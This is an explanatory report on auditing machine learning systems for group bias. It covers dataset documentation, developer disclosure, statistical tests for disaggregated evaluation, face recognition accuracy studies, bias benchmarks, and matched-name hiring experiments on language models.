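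Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no new labels. They train a model on the existing labels and compare how well it separates favourable from unfavourable cases within each group and between groups. Labels that are wrong at random are hard to predict, so the separation gets worse for the group they affect. But consistent prejudice can be easy to predict, and a model that reproduced the managers' ratings perfectly would separate the cases perfectly in both groups, so the measured difference would be zero.

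### Datasheets, data statements and provenance records

These checks are much easier if the people who create a dataset write down how they did it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this, called a datasheet. The dataset's creators use it to record why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. In its datasheet, the customer-service company would mention the 250 people without ratings and warn against using the data to judge applicants over 50.

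Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, document language datasets. They describe the reasons for choosing the texts, the language varieties included, and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators. Provenance records trace data through a system by listing each source, its licence and every change to the data. A recent form is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into a product.

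*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets against a list of documentation items based largely on datasheets. Very few datasets had more than half of the items. The study was first published in 2023, so some of the pages will have changed.

| Information | Share of datasets that provide it |
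|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already served | 95% |
| What each record describes | 92% |
| Missing values | 50% |
| How people sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When the data were collected | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

The items that matter most for finding bias are mostly among the least often reported. The website that hosts a dataset strongly influences what its creators report. OpenML includes information about missing values in its standard description of a dataset, so all 25 datasets from OpenML gave it, while none of the 25 from Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues recorded only whether information was present, so a page could do well on their list and still be inaccurate.

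Many models are also not clearly linked to their training datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1 percent of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the field provided for it. Many of the 1.9 million are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since fewer than 8 percent have even one "like". But about a third of the 3,338 datasets that the study traced through the supply chain had no README file, the usual place for a description. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that 65 percent of models that cite a research paper give dataset information, compared with 35 percent of those that don't.

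### What developers of large models disclose

The largest developers publish little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the topics companies were least open about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

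Part of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. A reader could learn little about bias even from a high score. The five criteria for the properties of the data cover size, languages, subject areas, outside access and whether others could reproduce the dataset, but not which groups of people the data represent.

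New laws have increased the number of disclosures about training data more than their detail. The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search in January 2026 found five. By the time enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 and thought 20 more were missing. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, most earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The group has since found 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* still describes problems with vague and incomplete information.

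A California law on training data disclosures took effect in January 2026. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic describe the data in broad terms, without details about particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their disclosures on these.

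### Data too large or too secret to inspect

The main objection to inspecting data is that it may work for 1,000 personnel files but not for the training data of a large language model, which runs to trillions of words and is kept secret by developers. Size is the easier problem, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the collection. With 10,000 random documents, an analyst can estimate the share of the collection that mentions women to within about one percentage point, whether it holds a million documents or a trillion.

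Random samples often miss rare groups. If one document in 100,000 mentions a small minority, a sample of 10,000 will contain no mention of it about 90 percent of the time. Researchers can search for relevant documents instead, though they will find only what they think to look for. *How far can bias go?*, by Thaler and colleagues, retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

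Automated tools can go through an entire collection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used software to find people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images and to label the apparent sex and race of almost 200 million of them. About 42 percent were men and 35 percent were women, with the rest mixed or unclear. The share of images showing people who looked Middle Eastern was three times as high among images with crime-related words in their captions as in the collection overall.

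The tools also make mistakes. Two people checked the software's labels on 648 images. On race, kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.64 between the checkers and the software and 0.65 between the two checkers, so the software did about as well as a person at a task on which people often disagree. The software labelled only how people look, and it could not determine race for more than half of the people pictured.

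Secrecy is harder to overcome, because sampling and automated tools are useless without the data. Outsiders can study open collections such as Dolma and assume that closed ones are similar, which is plausible for web text but less so for data that a company buys or commissions. They can also test a model's outputs without access to the data. This measures what users will encounter, but it can't show where a bias came from, and it covers only the situations that the testers try. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. A company that adapts a closed model can still run all six checks on its own records.

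### Whether clean data predict a fair model

The results of inspecting image data often predict how a model will behave. The LAION researchers took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated how often captions containing each word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, associated the same words with women. The figures from the data accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, and about 64 percent of the variation in the share of women in pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related collection. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people.

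*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also found that the choice of training dataset influenced bias in models of this kind, but that the model's design and the amount of data had no significant effect.

Language models are trained in several stages, and predictions of a model's bias from its training data become less reliable with each one. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance was 25 percentage points in the Dolma dataset and 35 in the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. After further training on example answers, the distance fell to 21 points, although 61 percent of the gendered words in those examples were male. A version also trained on preferences between answers wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

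In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), the language model OLMo 3 wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their sex. After training on example answers, the odds that it made the person a woman were 2.3 times those of the original model, and after all later stages of training they were 3.1 times. If the original model had chosen a woman half the time, the final one would do so 76 percent of the time. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones in the example answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so counting words in that dataset would not have predicted the change.

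Some of the shift may come from the test, because the original model needed a differently worded prompt. The stereotypes remained in any case, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be portrayed as women. A model can write about more women overall and still associate the same jobs with men, which helps explain why the stereotype scores that Yahia and colleagues measured barely changed in later training.

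Yahia and colleagues also found that measuring two datasets separately may not predict the effect of combining them. On one test, models trained on each dataset alone preferred the stereotype in 61.0 and 61.9 percent of pairs, while a model trained on a mixture did so in 63.5 percent. The difference is small, and some of it could be due to chance. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts to predict such effects before training, though its tests use preferences that the researchers deliberately planted.

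For conventional classifiers, the type of fault the inspection finds matters. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged training data from seven datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points, for two of the datasets.

| Change to the women's training records | Predicting high income | Finding disease in chest X-rays |
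|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Remove 80 percent of them | 9 | 3 |
| Remove all of them | 21 | 6 |
| Change 20 percent of favourable labels to unfavourable | 21 | 9 |
| Change all favourable labels to unfavourable | 55 | 48 |

Changing a fifth of the favourable labels did at least as much harm as removing every woman. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group made little difference. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too much attention to under-representation, and that leaving out the disadvantaged group may even be better when labels are biased. The evidence for the second claim is weak because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

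The undamaged test data also kept their original labels, so the experiment could not measure any prejudice that those labels already contained.

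## Testing a model group by group

Developers need disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's results separately for each group, because an overall figure can hide large differences between groups. If a model is correct for 97 percent of 900 men and 77 percent of 100 women, its overall accuracy is 95 percent.

### What to decide before the test

Testers should choose the groups, the measure and the largest difference they will accept before they see any results. Otherwise they can look for a combination that passes, and they will often find one because fairness measures conflict. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applies common measures to the same face recognition models and proposes an index of how much the measures disagree.

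Testers should choose measures that reflect the harm the model could do. For a hiring tool, they might compare selection rates and true positive rates. For a police face search, they should look first at false positives, because those can make suspects of innocent people. Testers also need to set the cutoff, preferably at the value the organisation will use, since a gap between groups can be large at one cutoff and invisible at another. Statistics can't determine the largest acceptable difference, because that depends on how much harm a difference would do.

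### How many people the test needs

Each measure uses only some of the people in a test set. To estimate a true positive rate of about 80 percent to within five percentage points, a tester needs roughly 250 actual positives from each group, such as qualified applicants or patients who have a disease. If one applicant in five is qualified, that means 1,250 applicants per group. If 2 percent of patients have the disease, it means 12,500 patients per group. A random sample rarely contains that many people from a small minority, so testers often have to recruit more of them.

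Each group's result also needs a confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The simplest formula for this interval is unreliable for small groups. If a model is right about all 20 members of a group, the simplest formula gives an accuracy of 100 percent with no uncertainty, while Wilson's formula, which is better, gives a range of 84 to 100 percent. Both *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox for such tests, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) use Wilson's formula for rates.

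Measures such as AUC need another method because they compare people who have a disease with people who don't. A common choice is the bootstrap, in which a program draws many random samples from the test data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure for each one. In a small group, some samples may contain no sick patients. The clinical study skips these samples, while *meval* makes them rare by drawing sick and healthy patients separately.

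When human labels are too expensive to collect in these numbers, a tester can have an automated grader predict the result for every case and use a small set of human labels to correct the grader's average error. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) adds a step that estimates results for categories with few labels partly from data on the other categories. The method was designed for categories such as types of task or conversation. Using it for protected groups is risky because it pulls an unusual group's estimate towards everyone else's, and that group may be the one the model fails.

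### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

US employment guidance treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply this standard together with a second condition, that the difference be statistically significant. They check this with a pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

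Here s_A and s_B are the groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the groups had the same true rate. If they did, z would be more than 1.96 from zero about 5 percent of the time, so testers usually call a difference significant when z is that far from zero.

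Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A, and 38 percent of the applicants from a smaller group B.

| | B has 100 applicants | B has 50 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from B | 38 | 19 |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Typical chance difference | 5.2 points | 7.2 points |
| z | 2.29 | 1.66 |
| Significant? | Yes | No |

The tool treats group B the same way in both columns, and only the number of applicants differs. With 100 applicants from group B, the confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 to 22 points. With 50, it runs from 2 points in B's favour to 26 points against it, so the smaller test's result is consistent with either a fair tool or a very unfair one.

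Failing to find a difference between groups is weak evidence that there is none, unless the test was large enough to detect one. If the true selection rates are 50 and 38 percent, a test with 50 people from group B will detect the gap only 38 percent of the time. With 100 people from group B, it will detect the gap 63 percent of the time, and it needs about 155 to reach 80 percent. An employer with few minority applicants could therefore pass such tests for years even if its selection rates differ.

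A tester who wants to show that two groups get similar results should check that the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies within the accepted margin. If that margin is five percentage points either way and selection rates are near 50 percent, the test needs about 770 people in each group, even if the observed rates are identical.

In very large tests, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 48 percent give a z of 2.8, although the impact ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the gap serious. The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. A tool that selects 95 percent of one group and 90 percent of another has a ratio of 0.95 and passes easily, but it rejects the second group twice as often.

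### Testing many groups

Each test at the usual threshold has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, so ten independent tests have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. The clinical study uses it when comparing each group of patients with all the others. The correction prevents most false alarms but also makes the tests miss many real differences.

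Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict correction in 1995. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a tester reports, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It uses each difference's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups were really the same. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its position in the list. The tester then reports that difference and every one before it.

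Suppose a tester makes ten comparisons.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, the tester would report six differences. With Bonferroni's, which sets a limit of 0.005 for all ten, only one would remain.

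Bommasani and colleagues examined 4 million job applications that the company pymetrics had scored from applicants' performance in online games. They tested each job separately, since pooling jobs can hide differences between them, and left out jobs for which fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 jobs they could test for Black applicants, 17.6 percent showed adverse impact before the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and 10.6 percent after it. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1 to 0.8 percent. Some of the jobs that showed adverse impact only before the correction may still have a real gap, but too few applicants for the corrected test to detect it.

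Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 people would have an average of 25 in each. A sensible compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, recruit enough people for those, and treat the rest as exploratory. The worst of the 80 results will usually look worse than it really is, partly because of chance, so the tester should check it on new people before acting on it. Groups that a program finds by searching the test data for places where the model does badly need the same check.

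### Face recognition

Testers have been comparing groups in face analysis for longer than in most uses of machine learning. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Results by sex alone or skin type alone would have shown a much smaller gap.

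Recognising a person is a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 NIST tested face recognition programs and found that most performed differently depending on a person's sex, age or race. These programs give each pair of photographs a similarity score and report a match if the score reaches a cutoff. In a database search, a false negative is a failure to find someone who is in the database, and a false positive is a match returned for someone who isn't in it.

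The two errors have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. For example, poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, partly because some groups are under-represented in the training data, so a better camera will do little to reduce them.

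NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes its current test of database searches, which uses 858,098 photographs to search a database of about 350,000 people. The gap in false positive rates between demographic groups varies widely from program to program, so a buyer's choice can matter a great deal. In examples that NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In another example, the rate was no more than three times that for East European women.

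The database affects each gap, because a group with more people in it offers more chances of a false match. The database had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are with someone of the same sex and region, adjusting for these numbers reduces the gap of 200 to about 60 and increases the gap of 19 to about 50. This adjustment is rough, because some programs do not search by comparing photographs one by one. NIST warns that the rates do not apply to other databases.

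Tests of police systems in the United Kingdom come closer to actual use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database for faces from crime scenes. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures. The table shows the false positive rate at three cutoffs. Its last row shows the share of people in the database whom the program correctly found.

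| | Cutoff 0.85 | Cutoff 0.80 | Cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Correctly found, all groups | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

At a cutoff of 0.80, the 5.5 percent rate for Black people averages very different rates for men and women, so it describes neither group well. The cutoff matters at least as much as the program. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 would remove most of the false positives and lower the rate of correct matches by less than two points. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

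A parliamentary committee wrote in 2026 that, with some settings, a search for an Asian face is 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white face. That ratio matches the rates of 4.0 and 0.04 percent. There is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain, because 0.04 percent is roughly one false match among all the white volunteers. A second false match would have reduced the ratio to about 50.

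The number of people also limits the precision of the other rates. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, and if the program confuses someone with a stranger in one photograph, it is likely to do so again in the next. Testing 60 women with ten photographs each therefore gives a much less precise rate than testing 600 women with one photograph each. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would have been if every search had been independent.

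The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. It also judged that it did not need to correct for multiple tests. Omitting the correction makes false alarms more likely, but several of the main differences had p-values below 0.001 and would still be significant after correction. Treating non-significant differences as equitable is harder to defend, because a system is more likely to count as equitable when fewer volunteers are tested. At a cutoff of 0.85, for example, the rate was 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory considered this gap too small to assess as significant with the number of volunteers it had.

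How much the errors harm each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the wrong top matches at a cutoff of 0.7, assuming that its share of searches equalled its share of arrests. Black women would make up 9 percent of these matches, although they account for 1 percent of the arrests. White men would make up 29 percent, compared with 69 percent of the arrests. If the police searched for every group equally often, Black women would make up 37 percent of the wrong matches. The laboratory concludes that whom the police search for can have a larger effect than the program's own bias.

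A replacement program did far better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of cutoffs at which the program made no errors for any group. At a much higher cutoff, the program found 95.3 percent of Black men but 90.2 percent of Black women. The error-free cutoffs gave no false match among 60 Black women, but a sample that small can't rule out false matches for up to 5 percent of Black women. The Police National Database also holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as the test, so a search of it offers more chances of a false match.

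The volunteers' photographs were mostly good, but those from real investigations often aren't. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported that officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The parliamentary committee had inferred from a minister's reply that police were still using the old program outside a pilot of the new one.

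Two tests of a live system in Essex, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, disagreed on whether a difference between racial groups was significant. Computer Weekly reports that a Cambridge University study, published in March 2026, found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. The National Physical Laboratory's test found a difference in the same direction, but not a significant one, and rated the system equitable at cutoffs of 55, 60 and 65, according to Essex Police (2026). Both results can be true for the same reason as the two columns in the hiring example. Essex Police had paused its use of the system over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the data protection regulator, the ICO, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

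Higher accuracy for a group does not always benefit that group. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, pointed out that an offender walking past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. A test can measure that difference, but people have to decide whether it is unfair to the Black offenders the system identifies or to the victims of the white offenders it misses.

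Each of these results applies to one version of a program at one setting. Similarity scores have no common scale, and NIST notes that a cutoff's meaning often changes between versions of the same program. An organisation therefore needs to repeat the test after updating the program, changing the cutoff or using it on a new population. Repeated tests can also show progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that group differences are shrinking among the newest programs that estimate age from a face, a separate task from recognition.

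### When group membership is unknown

Testers can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one. Where the law permits it, they usually ask people. The answers are normally the best information they can get, but many people don't answer or are never asked. Race was missing for 60 percent of the applicants in the pymetrics data, and employers decided whether the company could collect it.

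Missing answers can create an apparent gap or hide a real one. Suppose 250 members of group B apply, 100 of them state their group, and the tool selects 38 of those 100. If it also selects 87 of the other 150, the group's real selection rate is 50 percent, the same as group A's, and the apparent gap comes entirely from who answered. The organisation knows the overall selection rate of applicants who gave no answer, so it can at least check whether they fared differently from those who did. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because different groups could have different reasons for not answering.

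Analysts in the United States often infer race from a person's surname and address, using census figures for both. Suppose that 60 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 percent are white. Suppose also that an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents but only one in 4,000 of its white residents. The chance that the applicant is Black is then

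(0.6 × 1/1,000) / (0.6 × 1/1,000 + 0.4 × 1/4,000) = 86 percent

Wrong guesses about group membership usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups together. For example, the tool selects 50 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B. Suppose 90 percent of the people the analyst assigns to group A belong there, as do 80 percent of those assigned to group B. The measured selection rates will then be 48.8 and 40.4 percent. This raises the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.83, so the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

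Wrong guesses about race can also exaggerate a gap when the errors are related to the decision. If a lender turns down people from mostly Black neighbourhoods, white applicants who live there are likely to be both rejected and counted as Black. The measured racial gap then includes some of the neighbourhood gap. Guessing from surnames adds errors too, since many women change theirs when they marry. It helps to ask a sample of people their race and measure how often the guesses are wrong, separately for those the model selected and those it rejected.

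NIST doesn't have data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. To make the substitute more accurate, it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents and left out places such as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. As a result, the test covers few people of mixed heritage. The National Physical Laboratory didn't need a substitute because it recruited volunteers who stated their own ethnicity. However, these volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and may differ in other ways from the people the police search for.

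### Test sets that share the training data's flaws

Developers usually draw the test set at random from the same data as the training set, so it has the same faults, such as unfair labels and missing groups. At the customer-service company, both sets contain only people managers chose to hire, so developers can't use either to check how the tool treats the kind of applicant the company used to reject. The chest X-ray models that relied on drains would do well on test images from any hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain.

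A test set can mislead even if it represents the population perfectly and has correct labels. Suppose a program detects tumours, and patients in group B tend to see a doctor later than other patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tumours that are advanced | 50% | 75% |
| Advanced tumours detected | 95% | 90% |
| Early tumours detected | 60% | 40% |
| All tumours detected | 77.5% | 77.5% |

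The true positive rates are identical, but the program is worse for group B on both kinds of tumour. The rates match because group B is diagnosed later, so more of its tumours are advanced and easier to find. If group B had the same mix of tumours as group A, the program would detect only 65 percent of group B's tumours.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) concludes from causal models that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when data reflect real disparities of this kind. It recommends that testers state their assumptions about why the groups differ and reweight the results accordingly, as in the calculation of the 65 percent. If the data were selected in a biased way, comparing groups may be invalid without an explicit assumption about how the selection worked. Reweighting also requires a judgement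 about what to adjust for. Adjusting for tumour stage makes sense when testing the program, but it would be wrong when testing the whole health service, because late diagnosis may be part of the unfairness.

The surest remedy is to collect new test data from people on whom the organisation will use the model, and to label the data by a process that doesn't repeat the old one. This is expensive, which is probably why random splits remain so common.

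### Bias benchmarks for language models

A chatbot has no single task and no fixed list of right answers, so developers often test it on standard sets of questions. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2022. A typical item might describe a man of 25 and a man of 75 who both rang a computer helpline, followed by the question of which one had forgotten his password. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

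For items that contain the answer, the bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

A score of 0 means that the model's answers are balanced, and a score of 1 means that they always follow the stereotype. For items that don't give enough information to answer, this score is multiplied by the model's error rate. Suppose a model wrongly names somebody in 10 percent of these items and picks the stereotyped person in 80 percent of those cases. Then s is 0.6 and the final score is 0.06.

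A model can therefore do well by learning to answer that it doesn't know, whatever associations it would rely on if it had to choose. It has to choose when an employer asks it to rank 50 applicants. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have learned from them.

Making such tests cheaper can affect some groups more than others. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) examined several shortcuts with three recent models that handle both text and images. One shortcut used half the questions, which removed some demographic groups from the test entirely. The groups in BBQ overlap, and the study treats its results for individual groups as exploratory.

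Evidence suggests that benchmark scores are poor predictors of a model's bias in use. In *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (2024), Kristian Lum and colleagues adapted three standard measures of bias about gender and occupation to more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores did not correlate significantly with the realistic ones. The model that scored as least biased on a standard test was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than would be expected by chance.

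That study covered one kind of bias and a limited number of models, so it could have missed a real but modest correlation. Results on the realistic tasks also didn't agree well with each other, which suggests that a model has no general level of bias for a benchmark to measure. A low benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model will treat job applicants fairly, and an employer would learn more by testing the model on job applications.

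## Matched-pair experiments on language models

Comparing real applicants can show that a hiring tool selects fewer Black people, but not whether it responds to race, because the applicants also differ in experience, schooling and much else. A matched-pair experiment, or correspondence audit, removes those differences. The tester submits two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name.

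The method comes from field experiments on employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and reported in 2004 that white-sounding names brought 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap as about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger study, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points in that study. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

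An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experimenters usually send résumés that differ a little and assign the names at random. A language model does not remember earlier requests unless someone supplies them, so a tester can submit the same application under two names and repeat the test thousands of times.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Gao and colleagues collected 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview, one candidate at a time.

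When both candidates get the same answer, the pair says nothing about which name the model favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs with different answers. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the model favours neither name, the disagreements should split like coin tosses, and χ² will exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. Coin tosses would have put about 698 on each side, with a standard deviation of about 19. χ² is 186, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

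Pairing also makes the test more precise, because differences between jobs and between careers cancel out. Without pairing, Gao and colleagues would have needed almost three times as many applications to measure this gap equally well. The four pairs for one advertisement aren't fully independent, but the results held up when the researchers allowed for that.

McNemar's test checks whether differing answers favour one group, but not how often answers differ. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5. Of these, 1,382 favoured one racial group and 1,421 the other, so the racial gap was 0.16 points and not significant. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with names, since a model can give different answers to identical requests even at settings meant to prevent it. Submitting some applications twice under the same name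 would show how often this happens.

### A change of direction

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 14 models that significantly favoured white names, and the only one of 13 that significantly favoured men. The table shows seven of the models. A positive figure means the model favoured white names or men.

| Model | Released | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
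| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. Two more favoured Black names by a margin that was significant only before correction, and four showed no significant gap.

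Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, with an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which approved roughly 22 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points they attribute to Kline and colleagues' employers. The comparison is a little misleading, because GPT-3.5 said "yes" to 91 percent of candidates. Its impact ratio is 0.98, while the 2004 experiment's figures imply about 0.67. GPT-3.5 looks worse when rejections are compared, because it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones. An employer who interviews one applicant in twenty would need a much stricter model, and Gao and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how large GPT-3.5's gap would be if it were that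 strict.

Gao and colleagues favour an explanation based on post-training, the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. They suggest that GPT-3.5 repeated a pattern in its training text, developers then overcorrected, and later methods brought models closer to neutral. OpenAI's own models fit this sequence. But the panel has only one model from before 2024, and its newest, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) also lists an earlier study in which Claude 2.0, from 2023, already favoured women and minorities. Size may matter as well as age, because Llama-3.3-70B showed almost no racial gap and was released only a few months after the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

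### A planned test that found no gap

Lukk proposed that such experiments disagree for a different reason, the form of the question. He gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants, and there was no difference between Black and white claimants.

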